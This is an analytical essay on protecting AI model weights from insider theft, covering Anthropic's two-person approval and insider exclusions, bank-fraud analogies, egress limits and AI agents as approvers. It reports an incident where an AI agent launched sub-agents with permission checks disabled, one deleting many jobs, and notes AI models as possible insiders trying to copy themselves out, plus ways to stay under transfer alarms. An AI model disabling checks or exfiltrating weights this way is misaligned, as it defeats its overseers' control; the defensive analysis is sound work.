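Anthropic explained that the approval system makes an attacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to get the weights. It should work fairly well for that purpose, since the attacker must also convince a colleague who may know what the employee is working on. It is weaker against a dishonest employee. A researcher who needs the weights for a real experiment can give a true reason, get approval and then misuse the access, and the approver may never see how it is used.

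### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, Anthropic changed which of its own staff the standard was meant to protect against. It divided them into basic and "sophisticated" insiders. Basic insiders have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard was meant to protect the weights from basic insiders but not from sophisticated ones.

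The label "sophisticated" is misleading because it applies to any engineer who can fill in an access request, regardless of skill or planning, and excludes even an expert hacker who works in sales.

Anthropic has kept this exclusion since, but its explanation has changed.

| Date | Insiders out of scope | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised | the model would not add much to what a state could already do |
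| May 2025 | anyone who had or could request access, and all insiders whom a state had compromised | theft by a few employees would not significantly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | sophisticated insiders, defined as before | stopping them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had achieved |
| August 2026 | sophisticated insiders | no leading AI developer could yet stop them |

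The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason for the May 2025 change. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to help make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through stolen weights, which few employees could steal anyway.

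This argument works if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief puts them online, because even if few people could steal the weights, a single employee could then give everyone a model with no safeguards. Anthropic may have thought an online release unlikely.

By February 2026 Anthropic gave a more practical reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope. Its first Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models, said that defending against them required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second Risk Report, in August, kept them out of scope and added that no other leading developer met that standard either, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic's admission that it lacked this protection is compatible with its 2025 argument that it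 did not need it.

Putting these employees out of scope means that Anthropic does not claim the controls would stop them. They must still follow the controls, including getting a colleague's approval.

The exclusion may also weaken the protection against outsiders. In an online discussion of the policy, one commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals if it excluded a large share of its technical staff, because hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account. Two-person approval partly addresses this, since the hacker would need a second employee to agree. But if Anthropic's controls could not stop the real employee, they might not stop someone using that employee's laptop and name.

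### What the current policy requires

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind these standards, in February 2026. The latest version took effect on 8 July. Earlier versions listed controls for each safety level, but Anthropic found these lists too rigid for future models. It now commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to reporting any noteworthy departure from the practices it describes in its Risk Reports. It could therefore replace two-person approval with something else, but would have to disclose the change.

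Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which are much stricter about insiders than its own plans. Once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, it says, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use that access to help cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level by then.

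Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations on its own, because it fears that a developer that paused to do so would fall behind less careful rivals. It does promise to delay development if necessary in two situations, though it's possible that neither will ever arise. The first is when it clearly leads the field, and the second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk.

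Anthropic's own plans for insiders rely more on monitoring them. Its goals, updated on 19 October, are to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI analyse them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems, both by 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It also plans to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027, although it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list.

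Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering two trials that would have dealt with insiders more directly. One was continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. In the other, all staff, including researchers, would use models only through a controlled interface, without access to the raw weights. In April the company chose two other projects, one of them a small prototype of a highly secure research environment. The controlled interface is the more promising of the two ideas it passed over, because staff who can work without the weight files don't need approval to open them. It would probably also slow down research that involves changing the weights.

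### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic's models also run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on those companies' machines. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude. He believed competent attackers with that access could extract the weights fairly easily. Two-person approval at Anthropic would not stop them, because they would take the weights without submitting a request.

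Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception. Anthropic had reported in May that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. Habryka then asked whether these protections would stop a theft that a partner's executives supported. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the 14 May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with this concern.

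Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover this threat. He cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to him to include people outside a company who have authorised access. He also doubted that executives at these firms would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At that stage he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and security against opportunistic thieves would largely stop them.

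Habryka answered that the policy listed "internal employees" and that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood "insiders" to include a cloud provider's staff. He estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders on Karnofsky's reading, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that most of them worked at Anthropic. He was not sure why the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights.

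That clarification weakened Anthropic's case. On Karnofsky's reading, a data-centre employee who can reach the machines but has no authority to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the promise of protection still applies.

Anthropic can still keep that promise if its partners' technology is good enough. Another participant pointed out that Amazon had designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, could access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. People allowed into the building therefore can't necessarily read what is on the machines. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware had a long record of defeating such protections. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what secure data centres would need, which suggested to him that existing ones fell short.

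Habryka had the better argument about the wording, but it is less clear whether the threat is serious. He himself estimated only about a 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. The 2026 rewrite removed the disputed definition from the policy, but Anthropic repeated it in the February Risk Report, again referring to "systems that process model weights". So it remains unresolved who counts as an insider.

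### Other developers

OpenAI described a similar approval system in June 2024. Its staff needed approval from more than one person to access the storage that held sensitive research weights, and its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses.

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which staff outside the core research team could not access raw weights on their own authority. In February 2025, the company adopted RAND's security levels, recommending the second level for models that could significantly help with biological or cyber attacks and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. It made these recommendations for the whole field, so they are not evidence of the security it had in place.

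In its February 2025 framework, Meta planned to let only a core research team use a model it judged too risky to release, and only a small number of experts use a model in its highest risk category. It did not describe how anyone would get approval. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, which anyone can copy. xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing its most important model information.

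These commitments are hard to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI described a procedure, Google DeepMind a level of security, Meta the size of a group, and xAI a result.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The code's measures include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and regular audits of who has that access. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

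California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or insiders. They must follow what they publish or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. California lets developers choose their practices, so a company could drop two-person approval and still comply if it published what it did instead.

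According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which also covers the protection of weights. The European code and the Californian law both mention insiders without exempting those who have access, so a regulator would not have to accept the exclusion of these insiders in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

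### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about two-person approval at AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that outside auditors had examined its early design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also held several security certifications that required audits, but it did not say whether those auditors had tested the approval system. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic had expected auditors to check by sampling that the controls worked in practice. It wrote that outside reviews of effectiveness would continue, but published no results.

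The current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but this review covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

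Anthropic withholds some security details to avoid helping attackers. It removed part of the entry on two-person approval from its February Risk Report. ai.rud.is reported that in August Anthropic listed ten controls for protecting weights, including two-person approval, and withheld caveats about six of them without saying which six. This is a sensible precaution, but it keeps outsiders from learning when the rule does not apply, which is what they would most want to know. Some exceptions existed in May 2025, because Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

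Anthropic's public descriptions also leave out how many people can request access, how long access lasts, whether employees can choose who approves their requests, and how many requests colleagues refuse. A low number of refusals alone would prove little, but Anthropic could test approvers with some unjustified requests, like the simulated trades suggested for banks, and publish the result without revealing how the system works.

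An incident in the August report shows how a control can miss activity by insiders. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record that would confirm this.

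Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. But its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all AI use on its sensitive computers.

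## Which bank controls carry over to moving model weights

Two-person approval covers only the step in a transfer of model weights when an employee asks for access and a colleague agrees. At the banks, the worst failures came later, when staff recorded the trades and compared the records. An AI developer can also record transfers of weights and compare the records.

### One copy and five jobs

Suppose a researcher needs a model's 2 terabytes of weights on a new cluster (a group of linked computers) for an experiment. She asks for one copy, a colleague approves it, and a program makes it. A log records the approval and the copy. Someone then compares the log with a separate record of what moved, such as the network equipment's count of the data that left the old cluster.

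The division of work below is an inference from the bank cases, not a published standard.

| Job | Closest equivalent in a bank | Who should do it | Must never also |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask for the copy | the trader | the researcher | approve it, keep the log or do the comparison |
| approve it | the manager outside trading who lets a trader exceed a limit | a colleague from another team | ask for it, make it or do the comparison |
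| make the copy | the clerk who releases a payment | a program that can do little else | approve it, keep the log or do the comparison |
| keep the log | the staff who book trades | a system that nobody involved in the request can edit | ask for, approve or make copies |
| compare the log with what moved | the staff who reconcile with the clearer | a security employee | ask for, approve or make copies |

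As with cash, the most dangerous arrangement is one person both handling the asset and recording it, which for model weights means making copies and keeping the log. The person who approves a copy must not make it either, because approval is the only one of these steps that can prevent a copy from being made.

A small developer could safely combine some jobs. The researcher can start the copying program herself if it copies only what the approver agreed to. The person who looks after the log can also do the comparison if they cannot alter the network's count. Each transfer then involves at least three people.

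Software saves work, but anyone who can change the copying program can still make copies, and anyone who can delete log entries effectively keeps the log, whatever their job title. Two Sigma overlooked this when it guarded its models' code but not their parameters.

A narrow copying program is also easier to approve. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues note that an approver can be much more confident about a small, specific action than about broad access to a system. Google (2024) describes "safe proxies", programs that run only a fixed set of commands on an employee's behalf and require a second person's approval before the risky ones. Google uses them for production services in general, but a command to copy one model to one named cluster would fit the design well.

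If the researcher gets approval for one copy and makes two, the log shows 2 terabytes and the network equipment counts 4. The person comparing them should start from the network's count and look for an approval for every transfer, because starting from the approved requests would miss a copy that nobody requested.

### Evidence the requester cannot edit

Rusnak supplied Allfirst's exchange rates, Kerviel forwarded forged emails, and Klein altered brokers' quotes. Each time, the checker's evidence came from the person being checked.

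The main evidence in a request for weights is the requester's stated reason. Google's engineers link their reasons to a numbered record, such as a fault report or a customer's case, so software can check that the record exists and covers the requested data. For its more sensitive services, Google requires the record to concern an ongoing emergency. A linked record is better evidence than a typed explanation, but a researcher who opens the record herself has still supplied her own evidence. The approver could instead ask the team that runs the new cluster whether it expects the weights, since a similar call to Deutsche Bank ended Kerviel's scheme.

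The log needs the same protection. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can trivially bypass many tools that record the commands an employee types. If the system records only that someone opened a general-purpose session, a reviewer learns almost nothing about what that person did in it. The count of data leaving the cluster should therefore come from equipment the researcher cannot log in to.

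### An approver who can refuse

At Allfirst and National Australia Bank, complaints and reports of limit breaches went to the traders' superiors. An AI developer should choose people outside the requester's reporting line to approve moving model weights.

Engineers face the same pressure to approve requests as bank clerks. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk", and that the system is of little value if people cannot say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

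Giving the approver a different manager from the requester is not enough if the approver works for the requester in practice, as Kerviel's assistant did. When staff question a person's activity, they should also get the answer from someone else. In October 2007 the risk department emailed Kerviel's desk about a €10 million breach of its limit and attached a file listing the positions responsible. According to Société Générale's inspectors, Kerviel himself replied, and his manager did not investigate the cause.

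An independent approver may not understand the request. Google gives some reviews of emergency access to the employee's own team, since a teammate is best placed to notice a colleague repeatedly opening something they don't need. A reasonable compromise would be for an AI company to choose the approver at random from people who know the work but neither report to the requester nor depend on her. The company could also let her teammates see the request, so that any of them could object.

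### No exempt copies and no safe amounts

Klein's trades with future clearing dates, Kerviel's trades with a subsidiary and the internal trades at National Australia Bank all belonged to categories that seemed too routine to need a full check.

The rule should cover every file that someone could use to run or rebuild the model. AI developers may be tempted to exempt backups, test copies and compressed versions (which store the same weights less precisely to save space), but a thief can run any of them.

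Controlling who can move weights is practical only if the developer knows where its copies are. RAND noted in July 2026 that weights, unlike the ideas behind a model, can be kept on a few secured servers. Ideas also leak through documents and conversations, so they have no comparable checkpoint.

An approval should also apply to only one destination, so a researcher who changes the destination after getting approval would have to ask again. SLSA, an open specification for secure software development, has a similar rule for code. Under its *Source* requirements, moving reviewed code to a new setting generally requires another review, and reviewers must approve the final version, including any changes made along the way.

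Klein also knew that product control would not question a net discrepancy below $50,000. Suppose an AI developer investigates anyone who sends more than 50 gigabytes out of the cluster in a day. A thief who knows this could send 49 gigabytes a day and have all 2,000 gigabytes in 41 days. Keeping the limit secret helps for a while, but staff who work with the system will probably learn it. The developer should also add up the data each person has sent over several months, and the data sent out from each model.

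A physical limit is harder to get around than an alarm, because knowing where it is set doesn't help a thief evade it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a non-profit task force, sets out how developers could reach RAND's fifth and highest level of security. It proposes using hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. At 1 gigabyte a day, moving the 2-terabyte model out would take about five and a half years. A version compressed to a quarter of the size would take 500 days, so the developer has to set the cap for the smallest usable version.

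The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, as the draft acknowledges. Under the cap, the copy our researcher requested would have to travel on an encrypted drive if the new cluster were in another building.

### Who follows up

No one person saw all 74 alerts about Kerviel. Société Générale's inspectors also found that some procedures did not specify what a department should do when another consulted it.

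An AI developer could have the same problem. One team might see an odd access request, another a large transfer and a third a login at night, and each might seem harmless. Google has a central team look for security breaches because individual teams cannot connect events across the company. The SL5 draft follows the US standards agency NIST in calling for an insider-threat team that also uses personnel records. These records can be useful because conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes, but they raise serious privacy concerns, and NIST wants lawyers involved.

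One named person on that team should see every alert about a given employee and be able to suspend the employee's access. That person should not be able to request or approve copies of the weights, and someone else should review any alerts about that person.

Audit findings need a deadline as well as an owner. Barings' managers never followed their auditors' advice about Leeson. According to the FCA, Macquarie's risk assessments had recorded weaknesses in its controls, but the bank combined several controls into one entry and did not describe the activities in detail, which made the weaknesses harder to measure and prioritise. The FCA also held it against Macquarie that the FSA had warned firms about unauthorised trading as early as 2008.

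A deadline for a fix may achieve little on its own, because managers can extend it. A stronger rule would stop the affected kind of transfer if the fix is late, or require someone to check each transfer by hand. For example, if auditors found that nobody compared backups with the network's count, backups to new locations would stop if the repair missed its deadline, which would give researchers a reason to press for it. No bank in these cases had such a rule, so this proposal is untested.

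### How often would a bad request get through?

To compare the ways of choosing an approver, suppose a developer has 200 staff, one of whom wants to steal the weights. Each of the other 199 independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to help. Anyone else who reads the request recognises it as improper and refuses. These figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose each of the thief's 199 colleagues independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to help her. If she can choose her approver, the chance that at least one colleague would help is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹), although she would still have to find that person without alerting anyone else. If the company assigns the approver at random, the chance of a willing one is 1 per cent.

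Now suppose that 20 per cent of approvers agree without reading. A random request passes if the approver is one of them, or if the approver reads it and is willing to help. The chance is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or about 21 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of success for the thief |
|---|---|
| she chooses the approver, and everyone reads | up to 86% |
| random approver, everyone reads | 1% |
| random approver, 20% do not read | 21% |
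| random approver, 5% do not read | 6% |
| two random approvers, 20% do not read | 4% |
| random approver, everyone reads, 50 tries without consequences | 40% |

With random assignment, inattention is a much bigger problem than collusion whenever careless approvers outnumber corrupt ones, which seems likely at most companies. Inattention also makes free choice worse than the first row suggests. About 40 of the 199 colleagues would approve anything without the thief having to reveal her plan, and she may already know who answers fastest.

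Random assignment helps much less if the requester can keep trying. Even if every approver reads the requests, 50 attempts give her about a 40 per cent chance of reaching a willing one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If 20 per cent of approvers do not read them, three attempts give her about an even chance of success. Someone should therefore check every refusal for impropriety before she can ask again. Most refusals will turn out to be misunderstandings, so a quick conversation with the security team would usually be enough.

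A second approver reduces the risk that a request is approved unread from 21 to 4 per cent, but only if both approvers read as carefully as they would alone. If each relies on the other and the share who do not read rises to 45 per cent, the risk returns to 21 per cent.

Colleagues who are willing to approve a request may not be independent of the person making it. The four traders at National Australia Bank worked on the same desk under a boss who took part in the fraud. The SL5 draft quotes NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion, and choosing approvers at random rotates the duty automatically.

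The most generous assumption is that careful readers refuse every bad request. The company would have to rely on the narrow copying program and the comparison afterwards to guard against a researcher who makes a proper request and later misuses the copy.

### What the controls cost

**Delay.** If researchers make 100 requests a week and wait half an hour for each, they lose up to a total of 50 hours a week. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 proposal that security can interfere with productivity, but argued that developers could limit the effects. One way is to require approval only for risky commands, as Google's safe proxies do. Google also found that its strict rules for reviewing software could slow early development and experiments, so some of its work always runs without them. An AI developer could likewise exempt experiments that never access the weights.

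The SL5 draft would be much more burdensome. It bans interactive programming where the weights are, so researchers would have to test and sign all code before running it there. Its limits on data transfer might also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

In a team of five, a randomly chosen approver is one of four people the requester probably works with every day. The company can draw approvers from several teams, but a very small company may have nobody else who understands the request. It could ask an outside security firm to do the comparison, which requires less knowledge of the research than approval does. The SL5 draft makes staffing harder by requiring someone from its most thoroughly vetted group to take part in every operation on the weights.

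**Emergencies.** Engineers sometimes have to repair a system when no approver is available or the approval system has failed. For its most critical services, Google requires a second person even in emergencies, except when its staff are locked out. It keeps the keys for that situation offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything done by the person who uses them. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such emergency routes regularly and warn that staff may start using them every day.

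The emergency route can be narrower for weights. Engineers may urgently need to shut down a model, cut off a user or repair a server, but none of these requires copying the weights to a new place. They might need a copy after a fire at a data centre, and an on-call approver could authorise it. The emergency route could therefore allow almost everything except copying. This too is an inference, and a developer would have to test it against its own past emergencies.

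**Approval fatigue** sets in when people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Google's engineers warn that audits can become "rubber stamps" in a culture that doesn't take them seriously. They don't say how often this happens, and the 20 per cent in the example is an assumption. A developer could measure its own rate by planting improper requests.

The best remedy is probably to reduce the number of requests. Google studies each use of temporary access to see whether a safer tool could replace it. For its most critical services, such access has become so rare that a security team checks every case. An AI developer can similarly build a standard tool for a common experiment, so that researchers don't have to request a copy of the weights and approvers have fewer requests to review.

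### Can an AI agent be the second person?

An AI agent could read every request at any hour without getting bored or worrying about its career. This is a serious argument for using one, since inattention is the larger risk in the example.

Existing standards are mostly written for human approvers. At the highest level of SLSA's requirements for source code, two "trusted persons" must agree to each change, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. A 2025 draft described a "trusted robot" as automation that could "propose and/or approve changes", but SLSA later dropped that wording. In April 2025, SLSA reported that it had deferred the two-party rule because the topic was controversial in its community (SLSA, 2025).

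SLSA allows an organisation to permanently exempt a bot from two-person review of its changes. One of its examples is a bot that moves code from one store to another. That may be reasonable for code that people have already reviewed, but the same exception for a bot that moves weights would create an exempt category of the kind Klein used.

The SL5 draft adopts NIST's rule on dual authorisation, which requires "two authorized individuals". The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, and warns that attackers may write inputs to fool AI code reviewers. Anthropic lets Claude help review some routine code changes, but requires a second person for access to weights.

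Suppose an AI reviewer lets through 10 per cent of improper requests, compared with the random human approver's 21 per cent. Requiring both to approve each request would reduce the figure to about 2 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. If the human began to approve whatever the AI had passed, the figure would return to 10 per cent.

Averages understate the danger of using the AI alone, because wording that gets past a model once will probably do so again, whereas two hundred colleagues have different habits and suspicions. A researcher at the company may also have access to the same model and could rehearse her request where nobody would see the refusals.

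AI agents also request copies of model weights. If a researcher's agent makes a request and another agent running the same model approves it, the two may share the same faults, and anyone who has tampered with the model controls both the request and the approval. The conflict is worse when the weights are the model's own. For now, a developer would be safer letting an AI reviewer refuse a request or refer it to the security team, while leaving approval to a human whom neither the researcher nor her agent chose.

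## Where stealing weights differs from hiding a trade

The controls in the previous section come from banks, so they suit AI developers only as far as stealing weights resembles hiding a trade. The case for borrowing them depends on four premises:

1. The insider has to keep concealing the act.
2. Someone outside the firm has a record that would expose it.
3. Once the firm finds out, it can stop the loss.
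4. The insider mostly wants to hide losses or earn a bonus.

These describe the bank cases fairly well, but none of them reliably holds for model weights. Making the weights slow to copy can give a developer some of the time that banks had.

### One act instead of hundreds

A trading loss stays hidden only if someone keeps falsifying records. Kerviel entered 947 fictitious trades and Klein 426, and a clerk in Leeson's office made up margin figures day after day. Each false entry gave a colleague another chance to notice something wrong.

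Suppose each of Klein's 426 trades had a 1 per cent chance of exposing him, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would expose him is 1 − 0.99⁴²⁶, or about 99 per cent. Under the same assumption, someone who copies a model once has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed. Real checks are less independent, since Klein used the same gap hundreds of times and staff kept missing it. But even a bank with weak checks had many chances to catch him, while a developer may have only one chance to catch someone copying a model.

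The developer therefore has to apply several different controls to the same copy of the weights. Five independent controls that each stopped half of attempted thefts would together stop 97 per cent. They would stop far fewer if one administrator could switch off all five.

Someone who steals model weights still wants to hide the theft to avoid prison, but has no false records to keep updating. Two weeks of compulsory leave could have exposed Leeson because he had to keep renewing his false entries. The same leave would not expose a researcher who had copied the weights months earlier.

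Some insiders will want each new model and will have to steal repeatedly, as Iguchi repeatedly sold bonds. The bank controls work better against them than against someone who steals once.

### Nothing missing and nobody to ask

Asking an outside firm exposed several of the bank frauds, or could have exposed them much earlier. SIMEX knew what Leeson held, Bankers Trust knew which bonds Daiwa still had, and Deutsche Bank knew it had not dealt with Kerviel. A genuine trade has another party who keeps separate books and wants to be paid, whereas whoever receives stolen weights will keep quiet.

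The developer's own inventory would not reveal the theft either, because copying leaves every file in place. Even a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, would still match.

In the 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, argued that armies and businesses need different rules for computer security. Armies mainly want to stop people from reading secrets, while businesses mainly want to prevent fraud and error and so care more about who can change the records and how. Both need some of each kind of protection.

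Clark and Wilson identified two commercial safeguards. One is the well-formed transaction, under which staff can change data only through approved procedures that keep it consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic example, because every entry needs a matching one elsewhere. The other is separation of duty, the same idea as segregation of duties in banks. It divides the steps of a task among different people, so the records should match what happened unless those people conspire.

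This works because the records describe something people can check. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page about the model, gives a stock list and a set of ledgers as examples. Staff can count the stock, or the company's money, and compare the result with the records.

Stealing weights is a breach of secrecy. The thief reads the file and changes nothing, so the developer's records about the original remain true. Separating duties protects the integrity of records, which the theft leaves intact.

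Logging approved copies lets Clark and Wilson's safeguards handle part of the problem, because it makes each copy a transaction. But the log is supposed to account for every copy in existence, and nobody can count the copies outside the company.

A developer that rents its computers has one outside record of transfers, because cloud providers commonly measure and charge for the data their customers send out. That record could reveal a large unexplained transfer but not its contents, and a monthly bill would arrive too late to stop it.

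The banking lessons apply much better to tampering than to theft. If an employee secretly altered a model's weights, the file would no longer match its checksum, and a colleague with an independent copy of the checksum could find the change. The developer could then restore the original. Two Sigma's loss came from changes of this sort, which ordinary separation of duties could have prevented.

### A copy cannot be recalled

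Once Société Générale found Kerviel's position, it could sell it. The sale was expensive, but it ended the bank's exposure.

A developer that discovers a theft can cancel the thief's access and fix the weakness that allowed it, which may prevent a second theft. But the developer cannot delete the stolen copy, because the thief can keep the weights on a drive that never connects to the internet, and anyone who receives them can make more copies.

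Theft of other digital secrets is sometimes easier to contain than theft of model weights, because a developer cannot alter a stolen copy of its model. Peter Williams stole eight "zero-day exploits" from his employer, a US defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025, according to the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). These are techniques for attacking software through flaws that have no fix yet. They are also easy to copy, but once the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can release a fix that makes the technique much less useful.

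Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear. A competitor might benefit from them for only a year or two. The danger lasts longer, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after it is outdated.

Banks could rely mostly on detective controls, but a detective control on model weights limits the damage only if it detects the theft before the copy is complete.

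### How much time a slow connection buys

The best counterargument is that a developer can slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves its systems (an egress limit). Anthropic expects its limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems.

Copying a 2-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second takes about 56 hours. The time would be very different at other rates.

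| Maximum rate | Full model, 2 terabytes | Compressed to 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 56 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |

A thief who needed 56 hours and started at 6 p.m. on Friday would finish at about 2 a.m. on Monday, before most colleagues came back. Stealing the compressed version would take one night.

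The time is useful only if monitoring is continuous. Equipment that the thief cannot control has to measure how much data is leaving and where it is going. Software has to compare this with the approved transfers, and either the software or a person on duty has to be able to cut the connection without consulting the employee who started the transfer.

Suppose an alarm goes off after 100 gigabytes have gone to an unfamiliar address, which takes 2.8 hours at 10 megabytes a second. If the engineer on duty needs another hour to stop the transfer, about 136 gigabytes will have left, or 7 per cent of the full model. If nobody reads the alarm until Monday morning, the thief will have the whole model.

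An incomplete file will not run, but the thief may be able to fetch the rest later from another account. The developer therefore has to treat the missing part as already stolen and count it towards any future transfer.

Banks rarely responded this fast. Société Générale took three days to expose Kerviel after an odd figure appeared in its capital calculation, which is longer than the 56 hours. UBS staff left one unexplained internal trade on their list of exceptions for weeks. An egress limit gives a developer some time to catch a theft, but much less than the banks had, so the developer has to respond much faster than they did.

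The limit is hardest to set for the machines that answer users, because they hold the weights and also send data to the internet all day. If their normal traffic is 100 megabytes a second, a limit of 10 would shut down the service. A thief taking 10 megabytes a second would add only a tenth to the total, which could look like an ordinary rise in use. A limit for these machines has to depend on where the data goes as well as how much is sent.

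An egress limit also does not prevent physical removal. Someone with access to the right machine could fill a fast, pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive in about half an hour, and the equipment that counts network traffic would not detect it. To prevent this, the developer depends on blocked ports, locked rooms, cameras and searches at the door. The limit also fails if an administrator can raise it alone, or if an approved copy goes to a second site with a faster connection to the outside.

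Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. A thief would then have little choice but to carry the weights out, so physical security would become the main defence. The company reports that setting egress limits has already forced it to work out how data leaves its systems. That knowledge may be nearly as useful as the limits themselves, since nobody can spot an odd transfer without knowing what normal ones look like.

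### Insider cases at AI companies

The bank traders mostly wanted to keep their jobs, so they had to produce believable results. At several banks, unusually high profits were a warning sign. Someone who steals weights produces no profit for the developer to question, because any payment comes from outside. The thief may also be planning to leave.

Several employees of AI companies have faced criminal charges or lawsuits over secrets in recent years, but none is known to have taken model weights.

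Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

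A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, but the material "is still gone" whichever law applies, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* pointed out.

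On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Miller reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reported $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities connected to Ding (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). He was by then appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

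Ding finished uploading about eight months before he left, and during those months he had no false balance to maintain, as a trader hiding a loss would. Some companies check what departing employees have recently copied. A check of his last two weeks could have found at most the download, which went from a personal account to a personal computer. To find the first upload, Google would have had to look back about 19 months.

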